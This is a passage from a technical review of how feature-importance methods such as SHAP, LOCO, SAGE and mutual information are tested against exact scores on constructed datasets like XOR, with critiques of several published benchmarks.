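|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| XOR | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under OR, the network recognizes the bird by either part, so removing one has no effect, and the reference counts neither as important. Faber and colleagues had made the same objection to removal tests for graph networks. Under XOR, when both parts are present, removing either one changes the output by 1. These changes sum to 2, but removing both parts would leave the output unchanged. If only the first part is present, the XOR output is 1, and the second part scores 0 because there is nothing to remove, even though adding it would change the output to 0.

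This reference favors any method that removes one part at a time, and a method that removed exactly the same parts in the same way would score perfectly by construction. In the results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, methods that hide parts of the input had only a partial advantage. RISE came first on the time series, but RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP were all slightly behind the gradient-based methods on the silhouettes. One likely reason is that the three methods hid random patches or automatically chosen regions, which do not match the beaks and wings.

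A tester could also remove several parts at once, since the training data already include birds with several parts missing. Five parts can be present or absent in only 32 combinations, so the tester could run the network on every version of a bird, with absent parts replaced by background, and calculate the exact Shapley value of each part. These values could then be compared with the results of methods that estimate Shapley values.

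## What a test can detect: equality, zeros, order or exact size

Even with exact reference values, a tester has to decide how closely a method's scores must match them. Many tests ignore these values and check only that two interchangeable features score the same, or that an irrelevant feature scores zero. A method can pass these tests with scores that are badly wrong.

### Four sets of scores for one dataset

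For the XOR pair with a random third bit, the correct scores are ½, ½ and 0 if importance is the Shapley value and the total is 1. The table shows how four possible results do on tests that get stricter from top to bottom.

| Test | (5, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable features score the same | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The null feature scores zero | pass | pass | pass | pass |
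| Each XOR bit scores more than the null feature | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The two highest scores belong to the XOR bits | pass | three-way tie | pass | pass |
| The order is right, including the tie | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| The shares of the total are right | pass | undefined | fail | pass |
| Every score is within 0.01 of the correct one | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The equality test in the first row rejects the most accurate of the three wrong results, the scores 0.4 and 0.6, which are each off by 0.1. It passes the zeros, which are off by 0.5, and the fives, which are off by 4.5.

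With two datasets, a tester can also check whether a score rises when a feature becomes more important. For example, an XOR bit's score should rise from 0 to ½ when the other bit is added to the dataset. A method that always returns zeros fails this test, but a method whose score rises from 0 to 5 passes even though the size is wrong.

The equality and zero tests together accept any result of the form $(c, c, 0)$. Comparing the bits with the null feature also requires $c$ to be positive. Checking the shares then adds nothing, because every such result has shares of ½, ½ and 0. Only the exact test determines $c$. Shares matter only in less symmetric datasets. In the probability dataset with $p = 0.7$, for example, an order test accepts both the correct 0.7 and 0.3 and the incorrect 0.51 and 0.49.

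Pries and colleagues found three methods that return only zeros for the XOR data with the null feature. Their collection of 18 tests covers most levels of the table, but only three of the tests require a specific value for every feature. A method that returned zero for every feature in every dataset would pass ten of the 18. Its scores would never be negative or above 1, would never depend on the order of the columns, and would never rise when someone added a clone. One entry in the collection, based on a model named "null", has this record of ten passes and eight failures, which ties it for seventh among 468 methods. The equality test is especially lenient, since it also accepts two features that both score "not a number". The reverse of the null-feature test detects the all-zero scores, because it requires that only null features score zero.

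### The XOR experiment

In 2020, Fryer and colleagues drew 10,000 records from the plain XOR rule and compared seven ways of scoring the two bits. The published version of the paper, *Model independent feature attributions* (2021), reports the same scores.

| Method | First bit | Second bit | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 | not stated, probably log odds |
| Shapley values of distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 | dependence, from 0 to 1 |
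| The same, adjusted for the features' scale and correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 | dependence, from 0 to 1 |
| Shapley values of HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence | 0.16 | 0.16 | depends on the kernel |
| Prediction from one bit at a time | 0 | 0 | reduction in mean squared error |
| Dependence on one bit at a time | 0 | 0 | correlation or another measure of dependence |
| XGBoost gain | 1 | 0 | apparently a share of the total gain |

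Six of the seven methods gave both bits the same score. The exception was gain, the built-in importance score of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. The XGBoost model classified every validation record correctly, yet gain assigned all the importance to one bit, which could be either of the two. This is probably due to the order of the splits. A first split on either bit does not separate the classes at all, so its gain is zero. The next split, on the other bit, separates them completely, so that bit receives all the gain. Gain therefore reflects one order of adding the features, whereas the Shapley value averages over both.

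Gain is also the only method in the table whose scores sum to 1, the total that Pries and colleagues consider correct. Each of the seven methods would therefore pass either a test of equality or a test of the total, but not both.

The experiment by Fryer and colleagues in effect required the two bits to have equal scores and to score above zero, though the paper doesn't say how far above. Pries and colleagues write that the experiment checked only symmetry and not the accuracy of the scores, which is nearly right but omits the second requirement. Fryer and colleagues counted the zeros from the one-bit methods as failures. They wrote that these methods fail to capture the symmetry between the features, but two zeros are symmetric. The problem is that zeros give the bits no credit for their joint effect.

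### Scores in different units

The spread from 0 to 3.19 may overstate the disagreement, because scores such as 3.19 and 0.265 can be compared only if they share a unit or a total. For example, 5 miles and 8 kilometers are about the same distance, although the numbers differ.

The SHAP score of 3.19 cannot be on the probability scale. The average prediction for XOR data is ½, so no prediction is more than ½ away from it, and the two bits share that difference equally, so each gets at most ¼. The score is probably in log odds, the scale on which XGBoost adds up the outputs of its trees. If 3.19 is the average size of the local scores, each prediction is 6.38 away from the average in log odds, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8%. On the probability scale, each bit would score about 0.249 for the same model. For a model that was 99.99% certain, each bit would score 4.6 in log odds, although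 the model would classify the records identically. The size of the SHAP score depends mainly on how confident the model became during training.

Distance correlation stays below 1 for any nonlinear rule, so a value of 0.265 does not mean that the outcome depends weakly on the bit. According to the published version, a single Shapley value is a combination of distance correlations, not a distance correlation itself.

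One way around the problem of units is to check each method on its own scale, and for two of the measures this reveals discrepancies. The exact distance correlation between the XOR outcome and both bits is 0.530, and its square is 0.281. The paper defines its value function as the square, which would give each bit 0.141, but the published 0.265 matches the unsquared version. HSIC measures whether records with similar features have similar outcomes, and a function called a kernel converts distances into similarities. With a Gaussian kernel, whose values usually run from 0 to 1, the paper's formula gives the pair

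$$v(\{1,2\}) = \tfrac18(1-b)(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the similarity of two records that differ in one bit and $b$ is the similarity of two different outcomes. This is never more than 0.125, or 0.0625 for each bit, so the published 0.16 must come from another scaling or a misprint. An equality test can't detect either discrepancy, since both affect the two bits equally.

The other way is to normalize each method's scores by dividing them by their sum. SHAP, both versions of distance correlation and HSIC then give the correct answer, ½ and ½. Gain still gives 1 and 0, and the normalized scores of the one-bit methods are undefined because their original scores sum to zero. With only two interchangeable features, normalizing reduces a test of size to little more than a test of equality.

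Normalizing also hides whether a method found anything. Fryer and colleagues provide an example with five independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the rule

$$Y = 2X_2^2 + 4X_3^2 + 6X_4^2 + 8X_5^2.$$

They compared Shapley values based on four measures of dependence, after normalizing them "for comparability". One measure was $R^2$, which detects only linear relationships, and this rule has none. For $X_4$ alone, the estimated $R^2$ was 0.0043. Dividing such tiny scores by their sum would turn sampling noise into shares that add up to 1. The exact shares of explained variance are 0, 0.03, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.53, so the example could also have been used to test exact size.

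Normalizing also spreads an error from one feature to the others. Suppose a method gives the two XOR features 0.5 each and the null feature 0.25. Only the null feature's score is wrong, but dividing the scores by their total gives shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which are all wrong. A tester who sees only the shares might conclude that the method undervalues the XOR features.

### What earlier tests checked

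Pries and colleagues list 29 earlier works that use constructed datasets, and state that none of them gave specific desired scores. That claim is too broad, because one of the works, by Aas and colleagues, compared local scores with numerically calculated Shapley values. Still, few researchers seem to have checked the size of global scores. The most common aim, shared by 12 of the works, was to test whether a method can find noise features, usually by comparing the scores of features that are independent of the outcome with the scores of the others. Such a test can show that a method gives credit to noise, but not whether a relevant feature should have scored 0.1 or 0.9.

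Lundberg and colleagues (2018) built two similar datasets, with one feature more important in the second, and checked whether that feature's score rose. With some common methods, it could fall instead. Giles and colleagues (2022) tested order by designing several scenarios and saying which features should score higher than others.

Fryer and colleagues ran a similar test of direction. They trained a model on a rule in which four features had a coefficient of 1. Without retraining the model, they then changed the rule in ten steps, raising the coefficient of $X_3$ to 2 and lowering that of $X_4$ to 0. The scores based on distance correlation rose for $X_3$ and fell for $X_4$, as did those from SAGE and a SHAP variant based on the model's error. They call the results analogous "up to scale and translation", meaning the scores might differ by a constant factor or a constant amount.

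Explained variance and SAGE scores both pass a test of direction, although they measure different things and can differ greatly. Each of the four features has variance 4, so the explained variance due to $X_4$ falls from 4 to 0. SAGE measures how much the old model reduces its error by using a feature. If the model learned the original rule perfectly, using a feature whose true coefficient is now $c$ reduces the squared error by $4(2c-1)$. For $X_4$ this falls from 4 to −4, because the model still uses a feature that no longer has any effect, which makes its predictions worse. For $X_3$ it rises from 4 to 12, although the model has not changed and its predictions are getting worse overall. The published version warns against reading this rise as a sign that the model uses $X_3$ better.

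Owen and Prieur came closest to a test of size. In one of their examples, the function is $10^6x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1$ always equals $10^6x_2$. The first feature has a far larger variance and coefficient, but Owen and Prieur argue that the two are equally important because each determines the other, so the function can be written in terms of either alone. Pries and colleagues agree with the result but not with this reasoning.

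Another of Owen and Prieur's examples has only three possible records, in which $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. If $(0,0)$ never occurs, each feature again determines the other, so the share of $x_1$ must be ½. This exact value can be justified without Shapley's formula. If $(0,0)$ does occur and the other two records have the same outcome, they say only that the feature with the larger variance is more important. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three records, $x_1$ has a Shapley share of 0.738, but a test of order would accept any share above ½.

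A method can also produce equal scores because it fails. Pries and colleagues cite Sundararajan and a co-author, who noted this problem with conditional Shapley values calculated directly from the records. If every value in every column is unique, as happens after adding a tiny amount of noise, any one feature identifies the record and therefore its prediction. All features then get equal scores, whatever the function is. On XOR data with such noise, this method would pass the equality test but give the null feature the same score as the XOR bits.

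Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a similar gap in an image test that combines pictures from several classes into a mosaic and measures whether an explanation concentrates on the pictures of the predicted class. They object that the test checks the location of the credit, not its size. An explanation can put all its credit on the right pictures and still divide it wrongly among the pixels.

### Measures of partial success

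A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a near miss from a gross error, so many studies use graded measures instead. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use three, one for the set of relevant features, one for their order and one for their relative size.

The first is the $F_1$ score. If $S$ is the set of truly relevant features and $\hat S$ is the set the method selects, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|\hat S\cap S|}{|\hat S|+|S|}.$$

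The $F_1$ score compares the set of features a method selects with the set of relevant features. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no feature in common. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen select the $k$ features with the highest scores, where $k$ is the true number of relevant features. $F_1$ then equals the top-$k$ overlap, which is the fraction of these $k$ features that are relevant.

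The second measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces the scores with their ranks, gives tied features the average of their ranks, and computes the ordinary correlation between the estimated and the correct ranks. The third is a normalized error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\left(\frac{\hat\phi_j}{\sum_k|\hat\phi_k|}-\frac{\psi_j}{\sum_k|\psi_k|}\right)^2},$$

where $\hat\phi_j$ is the estimated score, $\psi_j$ the correct one and $d$ the number of features. The absolute values in the denominators keep positive and negative scores from canceling out.

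| Measure | (5, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ for the top two | 1 | depends on how ties are broken | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | undefined | 0.87 | 1 |
| Normalized error | 0 | undefined | 0.08 | 0 |
| Largest error before normalizing | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

$F_1$ doesn't depend on how much credit the irrelevant features receive, as long as they rank below the relevant ones. For marginal importance under linear rules, the boosted-tree library LightGBM had an average $F_1$ of 0.924, although 51.5% of its absolute credit went to features whose correct score was zero. Negative scores may explain part of this. A model trained on a single irrelevant feature can predict worse than a constant, which gives the feature a negative score. The feature then stays out of the top $k$, but the absolute value of its score still counts as misplaced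 credit.

An $F_1$ score also needs to be compared with chance, because choosing $k$ of $d$ features at random gives an average score of $k/d$. For Shapley importance under a rule built on products, the elastic net, a linear regression, averaged 0.362, while random selection would have averaged 0.367 in the same scenarios. The method also has the advantage of being given the correct $k$, which users of real data don't know.

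Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so errors of different sizes lower it equally if they change the ranks in the same way. The scores 0.499, 0.501 and 0 get the same 0.87 as 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Null features cause a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of 50 features are relevant, all with different importances, and a method gives the 30 null features exactly zero but reverses the order of the other 20. The correlation is still 0.84, because the null features are at the bottom of both rankings. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore leave them out, which would lower the correlation in this example to −1. But a method could then rank a null feature first without lowering its correlation, so the correlation has to be read together with $F_1$.

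The normalized error shares the weaknesses of normalizing, and it also shrinks as a dataset gains features. If a method returns 0.4 and 0.6 instead of ½ and ½, and correctly gives every null feature zero, the error is 0.08 with one null feature and 0.02 with 48. An average over datasets of different widths is therefore of little use unless every method is tested on the same set of widths.

Tolerance bands, such as the 0.01 that Pries and colleagues allow, test absolute size, but the result depends on the unit of the scores. The random forest that scored two identical bits 12.1 and 11.7 fails an equality test with this tolerance. If the software had divided all its scores by 100, the difference would have been 0.004 and the forest would have passed. A percentage tolerance avoids this, but it allows no error when the correct score is zero.

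Undefined results can also distort an average. Under the product rule, the elastic net often gave every feature a conditional importance of zero, which left the normalized error undefined in 262 of 600 runs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen report these runs separately, so the mean excludes runs in which the method found nothing even though the correct scores were not zero.

For marginal importance under the same rule, every correct score is zero, so none of the three measures is defined for any method. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen instead add up the absolute scores and divide by the variance of the outcome, which gives all methods a common unit. The correct result is zero, but XGBoost averaged 6.5. The elastic net came closest with 0.007, mainly because a linear regression detects almost no effect in a rule made of products.

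## How methods score when exact values are known

Pries and colleagues ran the largest comparison with exact answers, testing 468 methods on their 28 discrete datasets. They collected every importance method for classification that was available as R or Python code or was easy to program, which gave 196 basic methods. Some of these work with several prediction models or selection criteria, and counting each combination separately brought the total to 468. Each method ran with its default settings for at most one hour per dataset. A score counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the required value.

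### 468 methods on discrete data

The table lists ten of the 18 tests, from the one that most methods passed to the one that fewest passed.

| Test | Passed | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score is negative | 438 | 29 | 1 |
| Null features score zero | 283 | 184 | 1 |
| The order of the columns has no effect | 172 | 288 | 8 |
| No feature outscores one that determines the outcome | 141 | 326 | 1 |
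| A new feature without new information leaves the total unchanged | 92 | 369 | 7 |
| Interchangeable features score the same | 45 | 421 | 2 |
| Exact scores for one fully informative and two null features | 31 | 413 | 24 |
| Exact scores for XOR, with and without a null feature | 13 | 421 | 34 |
| Exact scores for all eleven probability datasets | 5 | 459 | 4 |
| The total equals the dependency on all features | 1 | 466 | 1 |

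Of the 468 methods tested, only the Berkelmans-Pries method passed all 18 tests. The next best methods passed 11, and 424 methods failed more than half. This gap is weak evidence that the Berkelmans-Pries method is better, because its inventors based the tests on properties they had already proved it has.

Many of the other methods do not aim for a total of 1. The collection includes F-statistics, regression slopes and summaries of principal components, which do not use the outcome. This difference in scale greatly affects results on the exact test with one fully informative feature. The correct scores are 1, 0 and 0 under marginal, conditional and Shapley importance, yet only 31 methods passed. The informative feature was scored incorrectly by 360 methods, and the two null features by only 89 and 88. At least 175 methods therefore scored both null features correctly and got only the informative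 feature wrong. If such a method gave the informative feature a positive score, dividing its scores by their total would have produced the right answer.

Differences in units do not explain every failure. The scores of 288 methods changed when Pries and colleagues reordered the columns. Some of these methods involve random steps, so their scores would have changed anyway, but the probability datasets suggest that position also matters. The version with $p=0.1$ is the same as the version with $p=0.9$, except that the columns are swapped and the rows are in a different order. When the correct score of 0.1 belonged to the first column, 412 methods missed it, compared with 435 when it belonged to the second. The other pairs showed the same pattern, which Pries and colleagues call unexpected and do not explain.

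Besides the Berkelmans-Pries method, four methods passed the probability test, and one of them was mutual information. This is the number of bits by which knowing a feature reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. The outcome in these datasets is a fair bit, which $X_1$ settles in a fraction $p$ of the records:

$$I(X_1;Y)=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p.$$

That is the correct score. On the XOR data, however, mutual information gives both features zero instead of ½, because it computes marginal importance. It passes the probability test only because marginal and Shapley importance are equal in that test.

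Two more of the successful methods work the same way. A consistency measure from rough set theory calculates the share of records in which the feature determines the outcome, which is $p$. The Fechner correlation takes how often feature and outcome lie on the same side of their averages and subtracts how often they lie on opposite sides, which also gives $p$. Both methods return only zeros on the XOR data. With natural logarithms, mutual information would be $0.69p$ instead of $p$, and the method would fail. None of the other implementations of mutual information in the collection passed, possibly for this reason.

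The remaining method, a random forest score, was the only one besides the Berkelmans-Pries method to pass all three exact tests. A forest averages over many trees that use the features in different orders, which resembles the averaging in the Shapley value. However, the method's scores always summed to 1, even in datasets with only null features, where the correct total is 0.

### Six prediction models with matching targets

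In the study by Pries and colleagues, a method could fail because of its unit or because it had a different target. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen removed both causes by comparing shares instead of raw scores and matching each estimator to its own target. For marginal importance, they trained a model on one feature and compared its error with that of a constant prediction. They used LOCO for conditional importance and SAGE for Shapley importance.

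They combined these estimators with six prediction models: three boosted-tree libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), the elastic net, and two tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2). The foundation models are pretrained neural networks that take the training records as part of their input and make predictions without further training.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen generated 50 datasets for each of 48 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 or 1,000 training records, 10 or 50 features, and a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of features. The outcome followed one of four rules: a linear rule, a threshold rule in which negative values have no effect, a curved rule that mixes linear, squared, sine and absolute-value terms, or a sum of products. Because SAGE is slow, they ran it only with 10 features. They also gave it the true conditional distribution of the features, which users of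 real data would have to estimate.

The table shows average results for the rules on which the models differed most. Higher is better for the set and the order, and lower is better for the size error.

| Target and rule | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, curved rule | Set ($F_1$) | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 | 0.549 |
| | Order (Spearman) | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809–0.868 | −0.028 |
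| | Size error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 | 0.139 |
| Conditional, products | Set ($F_1$) | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.789–0.829 | 0.365 |
| | Order (Spearman) | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.651–0.710 | −0.079 |
| | Size error | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 | 0.214 |
| Shapley, products | Set ($F_1$) | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.889–0.953 | 0.362 |
| | Order (Spearman) | 0.739 | 0.719 | 0.590–0.699 | −0.012 |
| | Size error | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.059–0.084 | 0.238 |

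The foundation models clearly led on marginal importance. On conditional importance, they were better at ranking features and estimating the size of each feature's importance, but not at finding the right set of features. In one scenario with product terms, 1,000 records, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, they were clearly worse at finding that set, with an $F_1$ of 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2 against an average of 0.75 for the boosted trees. On Shapley importance, the best boosted trees came close to the foundation models.

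More accurate models did not always give better importance scores. Under the product rule, TabPFN-3's error exceeded the unavoidable noise by 22% of the outcome's variance, and CatBoost's by 40%, yet CatBoost was slightly better at selecting the conditionally important features. The elastic net's excess error was 81%. A constant prediction would have had an excess error of 80%, because noise makes up a fifth of the variance, so the elastic net had learned nothing about this rule.

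Some of the rank correlations understate how well the methods rank features, because many of the true importances are tied. Under the linear rule, all proxies have the same conditional importance, as do all members of redundant pairs and all features that have a proxy. An estimator with even a tiny error puts tied features in an arbitrary order, which limits the average correlation to about 0.934. The elastic net reached 0.931 and TabICLv2 0.927, both close to that limit.

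Under the product rule, where every marginal importance is zero, XGBoost's absolute scores added up to 6.5 times the outcome's variance. The figure was 2.1 for LightGBM and 1.7 for CatBoost, but only 0.32 for TabICLv2 and 0.07 for TabPFN-3. The totals for the boosted trees are probably high because Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the settings, including the number of trees, with all features present and reused them for the single-feature models. A model may need hundreds of trees to combine 50 features, but with one irrelevant feature, those trees mostly fit noise, which leads to negative scores.

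Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that this protocol may account for part of the foundation models' advantage, since these models need no tuning. They did not repeat the experiment with separate tuning, but their results are consistent with this explanation. The foundation models' lead is largest with the marginal estimator, smaller with LOCO, and smallest with SAGE. Reused settings should also do the most harm in the marginal estimator, which removes all features but one, less in LOCO, which removes only one, and none in SAGE, which never retrains the model.

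### The same scores under several definitions

Raskutti and colleagues calculated each method's scores once, then graded them under several definitions of a null feature. The grade is the share of a method's total credit that goes to null features, so lower is better. Because the scores stay the same, any change in a method's grade can only come from the change in definition.

Raskutti and colleagues used ten rules and 18 features. Twelve features were independent noise, and the other six had a designed role, such as signal, proxy or link in a chain. For each rule, they generated seven datasets at each of three sample sizes (50, 500 and 5,000). They applied methods that explain a prediction function, such as permutation importance and Integrated Gradients, to the true rule instead of a fitted model, so training errors could not affect their scores. LOCO and SAGE need predictions from subsets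 of the features, so the team trained boosted trees to make them, or linear models for the squared rule below.

| Data | Method and disputed credit | Correct under | Error under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each relevant feature has a proxy | Correlation credits the proxies | marginal | conditional, risk, functional, causal |
| Chains of three features, of which only the last enters the rule | SAGE credits the earlier links | marginal, causal | conditional, risk, functional |
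| Pairs of near-copies, both in the rule | Permutation importance and Integrated Gradients credit the second copy | marginal, functional | conditional, risk, causal |
| Squared features, with noisy squares as extra columns | The lasso credits the extra columns | marginal, risk (for linear models) | conditional, functional, causal |

On the chains, SAGE did worse than all other methods under the definitions in the last column. Exact calculation would not have helped, because exact Shapley values also give credit to the earlier links. In the earlier example of dose, blood level and brain level, dose and blood level had 39% of the exact Shapley total, and this share rises toward two thirds as the noise between the links gets smaller. All of this share counts as error under the conditional definition, but none of it does under the marginal definition, because every link is associated with the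 outcome.

The knockoffs method creates an artificial counterpart for each feature, with the same correlations to the other features but no further information about the outcome, and checks whether the real feature predicts better. It pushed the proxies' scores toward zero, and the separation became clearer in larger samples, whereas correlation still gave them importance at every sample size. Knockoffs are therefore the better choice here for a scientist looking for unique information, but they would miss proxies that could serve as cheap substitute measurements.

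The grade counts only credit given to null features, not credit withheld from relevant ones, so a method that gave all its credit to a single relevant feature would get a perfect grade. The lasso probably benefited from this, because it tends to drop one of two correlated features. On the data with proxies, it did better under every definition than the methods based on predictive risk.

The labels for the near-copies are also debatable. Raskutti and colleagues class the second copy as conditionally and causally null, but in their formula the outcome depends on the average of both columns. Changing the second copy alone would therefore change the outcome, so the causal label appears to be wrong. The conditional label is approximately right, because the second copy's small noise term gives it only a little unique information.

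Raskutti and colleagues write that they do not intend to rank the methods. They present the grades as colors in a chart, so readers can see large differences between methods but not small ones.

### A benchmark of local scores

The studies so far concern global importance. Katakam tested local scores, and his benchmark includes his own method, AGOP-IxG. Like the older method input × gradient, it multiplies each input by the slope of the model's output, but it filters the slopes first. It calculates the slopes for all training records, finds the directions in which they are consistently large, and discards the other directions. It then weights what remains of a record's slopes toward the strongest directions and multiplies the result by the record's distance from the average.

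Each of the three tasks has 5,000 records, 20 features and three classes. The rule scores each class, adds some noise, and uses the class with the highest result as the label. Katakam trained one neural network per dataset, repeated everything with four random seeds, and graded explanations only for test records the network classified correctly. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation with the reference scores, and "noise" is the share of credit on irrelevant features. The last row shows what a method would score by spreading its credit evenly.

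| Method | Linear: order | Linear: noise | Sparse: order | Sparse: noise | Interaction: order | Interaction: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.536 |
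| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| Even spread | – | 0.75 | – | 0.75 | – | 0.70 |

AGOP-IxG has the best result in every column, but not all of its leads are meaningful. On the linear task, its rank correlation is only 0.011 above LIME's, while the two methods' results vary by 0.027 and 0.041 between seeds. On the sparse task, it is practically tied with SHAP. Its lead on the interaction task is much larger than the variation between seeds. On a third measure, overlap with the true top features, LIME is first on the linear task, SHAP is first by 0.001 on the sparse task, and AGOP-IxG is first on the interaction task. AGOP-IxG takes no more than 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

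Katakam, the paper's only author, invented the winning method and also chose the tasks, the measures and the reference scores. An independent test would be more convincing, though this does not make the numbers wrong. He lists other limits, including the use of a single network design and the lack of significance tests.

Input × gradient scored poorly even though the reference scores use the same formula. The only important difference is that Katakam applied the formula to the true class scores for the reference and to the trained network for the method. If the network had reproduced the true class scores, input × gradient would have matched the reference almost perfectly. Its rank correlation of 0.40 on the sparse task therefore reflects a difference between the network and the rule, not an error in the method.

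One likely reason is that the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data even though the labels contained noise. They must have memorized some of that noise, possibly using irrelevant features. Another reason is that even a perfect classifier could not recover the reference scores from the labels. The labels record only which of the three class scores is highest, so adding the same function of the features to all three scores would change the slopes, and hence the reference, without changing any label.

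This also affects how to interpret AGOP-IxG's low noise share. The benchmark scores methods against data ground truth, so a filter that removes a network's responses to irrelevant features improves the score but may describe the network less accurately. Katakam excluded misclassified records because the network may have used other features for them, but a network can also use other features when it classifies a record correctly. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that AGOP-IxG finds the rule behind the data than that it explains the model.

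### Failures of the method, the model and the match

When a method measures a different quantity from the reference, its values would differ from the reference even with the exact rule and unlimited data. This is clearly true of mutual information on XOR and of SAGE on the chains. Neither result counts against the method unless someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

An exact result that misses a method's own target counts against the method. MinSHAP, a variant of the Shapley value, scores a feature by the smallest gain from adding it to any set of other features, instead of the average gain. It is meant to find features with conditional importance. In the simulations of Raskutti and colleagues, it gave every feature a score of zero when the rule consisted of products. Each feature adds nothing when no other feature is known, so the smallest gain is zero, although the conditional importance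 is positive. The method's guarantee excludes such rules, but users can't tell whether their data follow one. The generalized covariance measure has a similar weakness. It predicts a feature and the outcome from the other features, subtracts these predictions, and tests whether the remainders are correlated. For independent features and a squared rule, the remainders have a covariance of exactly zero, so the test misses every relevant feature however large the sample is.

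Keeping the method and changing the model can show whether a failure comes from the fitted model. LOCO found few of the products in the data of Raskutti and colleagues, who attribute this to the difficulty of estimating interactions. In the tests by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, which used a similar rule, LOCO had an $F_1$ of about 0.8 with tuned boosted trees but only 0.365 with the elastic net. LOCO can evidently detect products if the model has learned them. In the tests by Pries and colleagues, the scores from AdaBoost summed to 0 instead of 1 on three of the four XOR datasets. By default, AdaBoost uses trees with a single split, so each tree considers only one feature and the model cannot learn XOR.

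Sampling also causes error, and it probably explains why all six models had nearly the same size error for SAGE under the linear rule, between 0.044 and 0.047. The elastic net predicted almost perfectly there, so little of its error can come from the model. SAGE used only 128 records to evaluate each model, whereas the other estimators used 2,000. Sampling also limited LOCO on the near-copies. Removing one copy reduces accuracy so little that the correct scores were no larger than the random errors in the scores of the twelve noise features.

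Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define model error and estimation error separately but report only their sum. Running each method on the true rule as well as on the fitted model would help separate them. This would be easy in Katakam's benchmark, where the true class scores are available as formulas. Input × gradient applied to the true rule would match the reference almost exactly, and any error left in SHAP would come from its sampling or its different definition of importance.

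## How far results on constructed datasets carry over to real data

A hospital that chooses an importance method because it did well on a benchmark assumes the method will do equally well on patient records, which may be noisier than the benchmark data and have more strongly correlated features. In a few cases, a short calculation shows how wrong this assumption can be.

### Too few records and too many values

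Pries and colleagues give an example in which their method goes wrong. Five features and the outcome are independent random digits from 0 to 9, so every feature should score 0. But the features have 100,000 possible combinations, so in a table of 1,000 records, almost every record has a combination that no other record shares. The five digits then identify the record and therefore its outcome. As a result, the estimated dependency of the outcome on the five features together is close to 1, and each feature scores about 1/5.

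The error hardly shrinks when there are as many records as combinations. If $k$ records share a combination and $k$ is at most 10, the estimated dependency for that combination averages $0.9^{k-1}$ instead of 0. Larger groups need a slightly longer formula. Averaging over all records gives these results:

| Records | Estimated total (correct: 0) | Score per feature (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.200 |
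| 100,000 | 0.905 | 0.181 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 0.083 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.026 |

Even with ten million records, the scores are off by more than the 0.01 that Pries and colleagues allowed in their tests. Their own datasets avoid this problem because the fixed draw produces exact proportions, which real records almost never have. In the bike rental data, probably no two of the 731 days have the same combination of temperature, humidity and wind speed. If so, the Berkelmans-Pries scores sum to 1 whether or not the weather affects rentals. Methods that measure accuracy on held-out records mostly avoid this error, because a model that has memorized random digits can't predict new ones.

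Sorting continuous values into bins reduces the number of combinations, but the score then depends on the bins. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss and the table holds 1,000 records of one irrelevant continuous feature. With ten bins of 100 records each, the feature scores about 0.08. With 100 bins of ten records, it scores about 0.25, and with one bin per record it scores 1. Too few bins cause the opposite error by discarding information from features that matter. Pries and colleagues leave open which binning comes closest to the underlying importance. They do not consider it a flaw that features with many distinct values tend to score higher, since extra values can carry extra information. In a small table, however, there is no way to tell from the score whether it reflects such information or chance.

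### Rankings that change with the data

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation between features and the noise in the labels. They drew two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 and labeled the records by either XOR, which uses both features, or NOT, which uses only the first. They flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels, giving 24 datasets. For decision trees trained on 1,000 records, they compared six local methods: LIME, a similar local surrogate model, three versions of SHAP, and Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in the prediction along a record's path through the tree.

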